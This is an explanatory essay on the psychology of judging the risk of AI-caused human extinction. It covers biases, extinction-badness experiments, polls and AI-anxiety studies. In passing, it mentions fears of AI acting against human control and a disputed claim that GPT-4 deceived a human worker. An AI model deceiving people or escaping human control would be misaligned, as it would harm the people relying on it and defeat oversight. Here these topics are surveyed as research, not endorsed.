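# How people judge the risk of AI catastrophe and human extinction: the psychological evidence

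## What would show that a view about AI catastrophe is biased?

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, permanent human disempowerment or deaths on a vast scale. Some people consider this a serious possibility (concern), while others consider it negligible or not worth attention (dismissal). Each camp has a psychological explanation for the other's view. Dismissive people attribute concern to anxiety, films and a taste for doom, while concerned people attribute dismissal to wishful thinking and a failure to grasp very large harms. Psychologists can test parts of both explanations, because both allege bias, a systematic error that moves a judgment away from what the available evidence supports. Psychology alone cannot determine how large the risk is.

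The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". Emily Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had over 150 million views two days later. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed it and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster.

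Within days, critics offered theories about the motives of the people giving the warning. Some called Hubinger's post fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guessed that a quasi-religious belief in salvation through technology drives the companies. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed the industry for imposing a story that draws on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines.

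Charges of this kind are much older than Coxon's post. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made one in a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that a stated probability of doom is little more than a report of the speaker's confidence, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. He wrote that such reports "tend to be inflated by the Availability and Negativity biases", and also by a social reward for sowing fear, which makes people look serious when a measured view would make them look naive. Pinker classed annihilation by AI with the Y2K bug, the date-handling fault that many expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000.

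Ten years earlier, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had applied the same psychology to people who dismiss such risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that people tend to underestimate extinction risks because humanity has never been through an extinction. Both writers use availability, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Yudkowsky added that because the prospect is unpleasant, people may search harder for reasons why extinction will not happen than for reasons why it will.

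### Likelihood, badness, priority and fear

A person who is "worried about AI" may think a catastrophe is likely, think it would be exceptionally bad, want it to take priority over other problems, or simply feel afraid. Someone can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others, and an error in one need not affect the rest.

A judgment of likelihood needs to specify an outcome and a time limit, because two people whose numbers look far apart may have answered different questions. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within ten years. Axios set it beside a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly". In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the technology writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) complains about a survey graph that combined extinction and disempowerment. He finds extinction by AI preposterous but gives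 disempowerment a probability above zero.

How bad extinction would be is partly a question of values, and Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber have run experiments on it. How much priority the risk deserves depends on how likely and how bad extinction is, what anyone could do about it, and what else needs doing. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might still rank it first, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million, while someone who puts it at 10% might rank it low because they think no policy would help. Much of Pinker's complaint is about priority. He argues that people have a finite budget of "resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that exotic scenarios draw it away from climate change and nuclear war.

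Fear also differs from a probability estimate. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a breakthrough in cheap nuclear power that carries a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years. Wiggins thinks most people would hold off. Similar figures for AI have entered ordinary debate without any comparable reaction. Wiggins's explanation is that an abstract, remote risk can leave people unmoved even when they accept that its probability is high. A calm person may therefore hold a high estimate, and strong emotion alone does not make a frightened person biased. If a survey only asks how "concerned" people are, their answers could reflect any of the four judgments.

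### The candidate biases, and which way each could push

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up found that the errors closely matched selective reporting in newspapers.

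Films offer many vivid examples of AI takeover. Hamiel argues that watching robots hunt humans on screen makes people think the scenario is more likely. Yudkowsky, who is himself worried about AI catastrophe, made a similar complaint about journalists who cite the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case. An inaccurate account of a real event can have the same effect. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) recounts how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle for it. One audience gasped at the story, which Quanta's writer, Amanda Gefter, calls "wildly misleading".

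Availability can also make people underestimate the risk, because nobody remembers an extinction. People on flood plains refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, and Yudkowsky cites research suggesting that they treat the worst flood in recent memory as the worst that can happen. People may judge extinction the same way, by the worst disasters they remember. Films could bias people in either direction, since they depict catastrophe but, as Yudkowsky points out, the world ends up being saved.

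Repetition makes a claim easier to recall, whether or not it is true. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a warning nearly identical to Coxon's, the post drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's total. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers two explanations for the difference: a public already angry about data centres, and an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility simply because it keeps appearing. A cascade can spread a sound warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

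Dread is the extra alarm that people feel at hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly on a mass scale and poorly understood. The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette (2023), attributed part of the fear of AI to ignorance of what future systems will be like and part to prejudice against "a metal mind". It is less clear whether AI inspires dread. Wiggins observes that people associate the word "nuclear" with bombs and meltdowns, whereas many see AI as a mild everyday convenience. That liking could also distort judgment through the affect heuristic, in which people rely on one overall good or bad feeling instead of estimating risk and benefit separately. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which good news about a technology's benefits lowered people's estimates of its risks, although the news had no bearing on the risks. Yudkowsky also admits to having reacted this way early on, feeling "not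 the least anxiety" about AI, the technology that promised the most.

Negativity bias gives bad news and prospects more weight than equally large good ones. AEI's *How 'Negativity Bias' Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023) blames it for much of the gloom about AI. The bias need not draw people to extinction in particular, because lost jobs and higher electricity bills are also bad news and compete for the same attention. Optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports, seems likely to make people dismiss the risk. A related bias, the planning fallacy, makes people underestimate how long their own work will take. In one study, students finished their theses 22 days later on average than they had predicted, and a week later than their own worst-case forecast. An AI developer who made the same mistake would expect powerful systems too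 soon, and could therefore overstate the danger in the next few years.

Scope neglect is the failure to care more as a harm gets larger. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People who think this way may see extinction as hardly worse than a large disaster, which would distort their judgment of how bad it is and how much priority it deserves, but not their estimate of how likely it is. Insensitivity to the size of a *probability* could instead exaggerate their concern. Pinker warns that people who can picture two scenarios equally well may treat them as equally probable. A vivid story of doom might then worry them as much at 0.1% as at 10%.

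Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line expects it to be only eleven times larger. If AI capabilities grow exponentially, that mistake favours dismissing the risk. The opposite mistake is to extend a steep curve past the point where it flattens. Neither forecast measures how dangerous a capable system would be.

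People engaged in motivated reasoning accept a welcome claim if the evidence allows it, but accept an unwelcome one only if the evidence compels them to. Comfort and a good salary give people motives to dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that there are also incentives to predict doom, and Hamiel thinks AI companies welcome talk of extinction because it makes their technology seem powerful and therefore worth investing in. Coxon's case doesn't fit that theory well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned two months before his equity would have vested, which suggests money wasn't his motive, though he could still have been motivated by attention or sincere conviction. For researchers who stay, a financial stake could bias their views in either direction.

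Nearly all of these findings come from studies of topics such as floods, birds and theses. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). At that point, it was a reasonable guess that the findings would also apply to AI.

### Why the cause of a belief does not settle its truth

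A fear of AI that comes only from *The Terminator* might still be correct. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. A critic may be right that the book reflects its author's unease with technological society, but the yearly chance of an asteroid strike depends on astronomical facts. Yudkowsky advises showing that an opponent has the facts wrong before discussing their psychology. Pinker concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real".

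The origin of a belief matters when people take it on trust. A television viewer who accepts Hubinger's 10% because Hubinger works on the problem is relying on his judgment, so any sign that something other than evidence produced the number is a reason to discount it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, usefully points out that Coxon can testify to what people inside the companies think, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. Pinker's point about subjective confidence is a good objection to bare numbers like Hubinger's, but it applies equally to a confident 0.01%. Rejecting a badly founded 20% also doesn't show that the answer is 2%, and the listener still has to weigh whatever other arguments there are.

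Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander quarreled over a similar issue in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that Pinker denied having made personal attacks and described his main contribution as a set of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Whether Pinker's reasons are sound, including his argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, does not depend on the psychology of the person who gives them.

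A personality study can settle little about whether a view is biased. Suppose that every anxious person in a survey puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and every calm person puts it at 2%.

| If the evidence supports | Anxious people, who say 20%, are | Calm people, who say 2%, are |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 points too high | right |
| 10% | 10 points too high | 8 points too low |
| 20% | right | 18 points too low |

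The correlation between anxiety and p(doom) is perfect in every row because its calculation uses only the anxiety scores and the stated numbers, not the probability that the evidence supports. In the middle row both groups are wrong, and which is more wrong depends on the measure. The anxious group's error is larger in percentage points, but the calm group's is larger as a ratio, since the calm are too low by a factor of five and the anxious are too high by a factor of two. The correlation also doesn't show that anxiety produced the estimate, because some people may be anxious as a result of concluding that the chance is 20%.

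### What each kind of evidence can show

Correlations between people's traits and their views on AI catastrophe are the weakest evidence of bias, because they can suggest where to look for an error but can't show whether the people who worry or the people who dismiss the risk are making it.

Experiments that change only the wording of a question can show that people's judgments contain an error. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, people rated their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. A measure "saving 150 lives" averaged 10.4, and one "saving 98% of 150 lives" averaged 13.6, although the second saves fewer people. No set of facts justifies that pattern. Similarly, if two equivalent descriptions of AI risk produced different probabilities, at least one of those probabilities would be wrong, though the experiment would not show which. This test works only if the two descriptions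 give the same information.

Experiments that give people new arguments test more directly whether a view responds to reasons, but their results are harder to interpret. Someone who raises their estimate of the risk from 2% to 6% after a good argument may have learned something, and someone who doesn't change their estimate may have heard the argument before. Bias becomes the better explanation when weak arguments move people as much as strong ones, or when each side accepts only the arguments it likes. Yudkowsky cites a study in which students read balanced arguments on gun control and affirmative action and ended up with more extreme versions of their original views. Politically knowledgeable students were more prone to this because they had more knowledge they could use against arguments they disliked.

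Only forecasts checked against events can show both the direction and the size of an error. Forecasters have to write them down in advance, because knowing an outcome can change how likely it seems to have been. Yudkowsky describes an experiment on a real legal case in which 76% of people who did not know the outcome thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions, while 57% of those who knew it had happened called the lack of precautions negligent. Forecasters also need to answer many questions to test their calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. In another study he cites, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right turned out to be right 73% of the time. Yudkowsky himself once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, but by 2008 he had rejected the figure as "complete gibberish".

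Extinction itself is a poor subject for this test. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If the period passes safely, that will be only weak evidence for the calm group's view, because the calm group in the example gave survival a 98% chance and the anxious group gave it 80%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. Researchers therefore have to score people on nearer events, such as the pace of AI progress, and assume that accuracy about those carries over to the risk of extinction.

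## How bad, how likely and how urgent do people think extinction is?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) report some of the experiments that Yudkowsky found missing in 2008. They studied how bad ordinary people think human extinction would be. Earlier surveys had measured only whether people expected extinction. A slight majority did not, and most of the others thought it was at least 500 years away.

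The researchers first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, averaging 6.0 on a seven-point scale. They leaned towards funding prevention ahead of education, health care and social security, with an average of 5.4 on a scale whose midpoint was 4. It is easy to give extinction priority in a survey devoted to it, and later research found people less willing to put it first.

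### Parfit's three outcomes

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and asked whether the difference between the first two or the last two is greater. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% dying is greater, because humanity could recover from the lesser war and might then have a very long future. He predicted that most people would think the difference between peace and 99% dying is greater.

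Before testing this, Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the deaths unspecified, and had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. The new numbers should make people more likely to give Parfit's answer, because the first step now involves four times as many deaths as the second, compared with 99 times as many in his version.

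Even so, only 23% of the British participants who answered this plain version, the control condition, found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants, assigned at random, saw one of four variants:

- The catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras instead of its people.
- It left 80% or 100% of people sterile instead of killing them.
- The text reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from losing 80% but not from losing everyone (the "salience" condition).
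- Survival, including survival after the 80% catastrophe, led to a very long future without war, crime or depression (the "utopia" condition).

The researchers repeated the whole experiment with Americans, but gave only the plain and utopia versions to Oxford students and to 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
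|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, who made up 17% of the British control group and about a third of the Oxford one. The pattern holds if those people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British shares are then 19% for the control version, 39% for the salience version and 67% for the utopia version.

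Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answer the plain question by thinking about the victims, and by that measure a catastrophe that kills 80% already does most of the harm that extinction would. People feel less sympathy for zebras, so the loss of the species stands out more. The sterilisation scenario was meant to make the loss of humanity stand out in the same way, since it ends humanity without killing anyone, but its effect in the American sample was not statistically significant and it provides weaker evidence.

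The reminder about long-term consequences is the best test of whether people had overlooked something. Participants could have worked out everything in it for themselves, yet it doubled the British share. Many people in the control group had probably not thought about the lost future. Schubert, in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, infers that lay views may be "relatively unstable". But the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for, and half of those who read it still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. The utopia result differs because those participants learned something new, that extinction would destroy something wonderful, and it is not inconsistent to change one's answer in response to a new fact.

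In the British and American samples, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures a tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to side with Parfit. The authors take this as a hint that careful thought leads to his view, but the connection is weak. The coefficients they report imply an odds ratio of about 1.2 in each sample, where 1 would mean no connection. (The paper prints 1.6 for the British sample, which does not match its own coefficient.)

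The 86% among people devoted to reducing existential risk is 24 of 28 respondents. The researchers recruited this group through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. They suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may motivate people to work on preventing it. People may also pick up Parfit's argument after joining these circles, where it is well known.

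These results don't show that the public is wrong. Someone who believes that a catastrophe is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills and those who survive it will pick the first difference however long they reflect. Many of Parfit's readers knowingly hold this moral position. It isn't scope neglect either, since a person who counted the deaths exactly would give the same answer. The experiments also didn't measure how likely people think extinction is, and no version mentioned AI.

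Some evidence suggests that people care about humanity's survival apart from the welfare of the people in it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people prefer a small population that lasts, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that dies out sooner. So the control group's answers may understate how much people value the future when they think about it.

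### A 5% chance and a 30% threshold

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants saw preventing extinction as a priority that deserves far more resources than it gets. The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%. Asked how high the chance would have to be for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority, Americans gave a median answer of about 30%. Consistent with this, participants ranked extinction as one important issue among several.

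A 5% chance of losing about 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 400 million lives, or an average of 4 million a year over a century. At the 30% threshold, the expected loss would be 2.4 billion. People who accept the 5% and still don't put extinction first have not necessarily failed to do this multiplication.

The multiplication depends on moral assumptions, however. A 5% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 400 million people only if every death counts equally, the harms add up, and a gamble is as bad as its average result. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst case would rank extinction higher than this calculation does, and someone who discounts improbable outcomes would rank it lower. Even under these assumptions, a programme that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, and judging whether that beats spending the same money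 on disease or poverty requires information about costs, which the 400 million figure doesn't include.

Counting future people changes the calculation far more than any of this. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose conservative estimate of humanity's potential is at least 10^16 future lives. If those lives count in full, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. But this also assumes that it is good to bring happy people into existence, which the public doesn't clearly believe. The Americans in Schubert's first study averaged 4.5 out of 7, just above the midpoint, when asked whether an additional happy person makes the world better.

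The 30% threshold is therefore not an error in itself. To defend it, though, someone who accepts both the 5% and the simple sum, and who thinks extinction is as preventable as other problems, would have to name another problem with an expected death toll above 400 million.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities with "reason-based interventions", but found those priorities hard to shift. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, a few sentences about the future were enough to change how bad people thought extinction was. Perhaps people hold firmer views on how society should spend its money than on an unfamiliar philosophical puzzle. The resistance could reflect stubbornness, weak arguments, or good reasons people had for caring about other issues as well.

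### What polls about AI extinction measure

Many polls about AI rely on the ambiguous word "concerned". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans are very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. "Could potentially threaten" is a low bar, so a respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably choose "somewhat concerned". Some respondents may also have been thinking of human misuse, since 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

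Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First had asked 2,064 American adults how great a risk there is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A headline could report this as 63% or 37%, depending on whether "moderate" counts, and nobody knows what probability respondents meant by that word.

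People can also think extinction is likely without treating it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, three months before Coxon's resignation post. About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI. "Don't care" overstates this result, because the data don't distinguish a voter who ranked AI third from one who never thinks about it. Still, some of these people probably didn't mean "likely" in the same way they would if they said rain was likely tomorrow.

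Concern about AI again looks smaller when people compare it with other dangers. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans chose up to three causes of human extinction that they considered most likely. Of these respondents, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% robots or AI. YouGov ran this survey a year before the warnings of September 2026, so part of the gap between its 16% and Quinnipiac's 73% may reflect a real change of opinion. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that change among liberals. But YouGov had asked both kinds of question in one poll in April 2023, and 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, while AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes.

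Britons answer similarly. Three quarters told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but the think tank Rethink Priorities found that the British public worries much less about AI risk than about nuclear weapons or climate change.

YouGov's 2023 poll also produced inconsistent answers. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned respondents were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The general question should have drawn at least as much concern, because it covers extinction by any cause, including nuclear weapons. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more probable than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable explanation is that the list of causes reminded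 people of dangers they hadn't been thinking about. Naming a cause can therefore raise the concern that pollsters measure, although for AI the gap was only three points, within the margin of error. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without saying which, 41% were concerned.

Changing the wording or order of questions doesn't always change the results much. An earlier YouGov poll in April 2023 asked about extinction straight after a question that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected this had pushed up the result, but YouGov moved the question and got 46% again. It also randomly assigned people to one of three descriptions of a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the supporters' argument and 60% with arguments from both sides.

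Even when people give a number, "the public's p(doom)" depends greatly on which summary figure is used. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, because a minority gave very high figures. About 13% said zero. Multiplied by 8 billion lives, the most common answer implies 80 million expected deaths, the median 1.2 billion and the mean 2.1 billion.

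These numbers look even less reliable when compared with other surveys. When Rethink Priorities (2023) used verbal options in an earlier survey, in April, an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" for extinction by AI. That is hard to reconcile with half the country giving 15% or more, although a change in the time limit may explain part of the difference, since the April survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years. The median of 15% for AI alone is also three times the 5% that Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from every cause over roughly the same period. The samples and questions differed, but extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Rethink Priorities itself cautions that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what those percentages imply.

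*End of world beliefs are common* reports that a third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetime. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a median doesn't show how high the top third of answers are, and "the end of the world" can mean something other than human extinction, such as a religious event.

People fear AI less in daily life than most of these figures suggest. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and found that 56% worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all, although people agreed on average that AI poses significant danger. The numbers are high again when surveys ask about importance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human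 control. About as many want the government to prioritise protecting workers, and respondents did not have to choose between the two.

### The reasons people gave for rejecting an extinction warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers and executives. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorises the comments of the 342 people who disagreed. A comment could fall into several categories.

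The most common objection, in 36% of comments, was that other problems matter more. Younger people raised this objection more than older people (43% against 28%), and climate change came up often. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% said humans would keep AI under control, about 9% mentioned AI's benefits, and 5% thought AI could not do harm, usually because it lacks feelings or awareness.

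Some people in the largest group were not dismissing the risk. The statement listed AI alongside nuclear war, and many objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. "Alongside" can mean that AI is as serious as the other dangers or only that it belongs on the same list, and someone who rejected the first meaning might have accepted the second.

The answers also reflect the AI of 2023. One person could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and concluded that "we're not close to this". Another thought AI would "only do as programed". By the time of Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, and fewer people may now find those reasons convincing. Even in 2023, "not yet" was an incomplete argument, because it also assumes there will be time to act once the danger is visible, and few respondents stated that assumption.

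Only about ten people, or 2.9% of the comments, attributed the fear of AI to science fiction, an explanation that professional critics often give. The sample was small and not weighted to match the population, so the percentages are rough. A more serious problem, which Rethink Priorities acknowledges, is that people may not know why they believe what they do and may make up a reason when asked. A respondent who cites climate change may have compared the two risks carefully or may find one of them too unpleasant to think about, and the comment would be the same in either case.

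## Who worries about AI catastrophe, and who dismisses it?

Since people may not know why they hold a view, psychologists also measure their traits and look for correlations with what they believe. Correlations can show whether the stereotypes of the anxious doomer and the complacent optimist are roughly accurate, but not which group is wrong. Testing those stereotypes requires measuring the right belief, and most researchers measured something much broader than a fear of extinction.

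### What AI anxiety scales measure

AI anxiety is fear or unease about AI, as measured by questionnaires. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) combined several existing questionnaires into 63 statements covering nine dimensions of AI anxiety. Between July and October 2024, 1,151 adults rated the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Dimension | Statements | Sample statement |
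|---|---|---|
| General AI anxiety | 16 | "I feel uneasy about the increasing role of AI in daily life." |
| Confidence with technology (self-efficacy) | 10 | "I am confident in using technology to solve problems." |
| AI learning orientation | 8 | "I am willing to learn more about AI technologies." |
| AI interaction anxiety | 6 | "I feel uncomfortable interacting with AI agents." |
| Job replacement anxiety | 6 | "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses." |
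| Technophobia | 5 | "I avoid new technologies whenever possible." |
| Technoparanoia | 5 | "AI is being secretly used to monitor society." |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI." |
| Cybernetic revolt fear | 3 | "AI may one day act against human control." |

Only the three statements on cybernetic revolt are closely related to AI catastrophe, and the sample statement doesn't mention anyone dying. Raising all three answers from 1 to 5 would add 12 points to a simple total that runs from 63 to 315. Someone terrified of extinction but relaxed about jobs, chatbots and gadgets would therefore score lower than someone with the opposite worries. Another 18 statements measure confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI, which are not fears. The average score for cybernetic revolt was 3.03, almost exactly the midpoint, and answers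 varied more than on any other dimension.

Some of the labels also make opinions sound like symptoms. A respondent who agrees that AI is secretly monitoring society scores higher on "technoparanoia", whether they got the idea from a conspiracy forum or from reading about police use of facial recognition. "Sociotechnical blindness" is an odd name for the belief that *other* people overlook AI's consequences. These two dimensions were the best predictors of general AI anxiety. Uğur and Dursun conclude that this anxiety depends more on psychological dispositions and experience with technology than on demographics. But both dimensions consist of beliefs about what AI is doing to society, so the result may only mean that people who think AI is causing harm feel uneasy about it. The researchers left fear of cybernetic revolt out of that analysis.

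In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, the psychiatrist So Hye Jo (2026) sorts AI anxiety into five domains: fear of failing to keep up, of losing a job or role, of being watched and judged by opaque systems, of the boundary between humans and machines dissolving, and of AI threatening humanity's future. The questionnaire Jo presents as representative, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, covers learning, job displacement, sociotechnical blindness and fear of human-like AI. It has no separate dimension for human survival, so someone who has never thought about extinction could score high on it.

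Jo does not regard AI anxiety as a psychiatric diagnosis. Jo thinks clinicians have to work out whether a patient's fear is proportionate to the threat. This is easier for job loss, where a clinician can at least ask what the patient does for a living, than for extinction, where experts disagree about the risk. Jo's other criteria include lost sleep, social withdrawal and suicidal thoughts, which a clinician can assess and treat without deciding whether the patient's p(doom) is too high.

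Someone with a high total score for concern about AI is still more likely than average to worry about superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in essentially every domain). *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey for the website Clearer Thinking, in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence. People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers. But a correlation of 0.48 means that one concern explains less than a quarter of the variation in another, and part of the correlation may come from people who tick the same box all the way down a page.

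### Neuroticism, loneliness and conspiracy mentality

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* comes closest to testing the stereotype that people who fear AI catastrophe are anxious people. In June 2023 they surveyed 402 US residents, half of whom first used a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier people and people higher in neuroticism (the tendency to feel worry, fear and low mood easily) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Views were more favourable among people who were agreeable, had better social skills and self-esteem, or were comfortable with technology.

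Hedrih reports the direction of these links but not their size. With 402 participants, a correlation of 0.1 would be statistically significant, although it would explain just 1% of the differences between people. Despite the "p(doom)" in the title, the statements also don't measure probability estimates, and "I worry that AI will take over the world" mixes a belief with an emotion. If a nervous person and a calm person both put the chance of a takeover at 5%, the nervous one is more likely to agree that they *worry* about it. Neuroticism could therefore correlate with the answers even if it had no effect on anyone's estimate.

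Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, expected neurotic people to view AI more negatively but found no significant link. Their 298 American participants answered a 12-item questionnaire about their thoughts, feelings and intentions towards AI in general. It measures how much people like AI, not whether they expect a catastrophe. That may explain the different result, and so may the study's adjustment for age, gender and other traits. There is little evidence that neurotic people are especially prone to fear an AI catastrophe.

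Stein and colleagues found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots, had more negative attitudes to AI. People one standard deviation higher on this trait were 0.22 standard deviations more negative, or slightly less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. More agreeable people were more positive, by a somewhat larger margin (0.29), and older people were more negative. Narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, callous streak) and psychopathy, together known as the Dark Triad, made no significant difference. All eleven predictors combined explained only 14% of the variation in attitudes.

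Stein and colleagues attribute both results to trust. Agreeable people tend to trust the companies and officials behind AI, while conspiracy-minded people suspect them. Neither tendency reliably indicates whether a particular company deserves trust. A historian might well agree with one statement on the conspiracy scale, that many important things happen "which the public is never informed about". Distrust of AI companies is also far too common to be a mark of conspiracy thinking, since 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Stein and colleagues also stress that negative attitudes to AI are "not necessarily unjustified".

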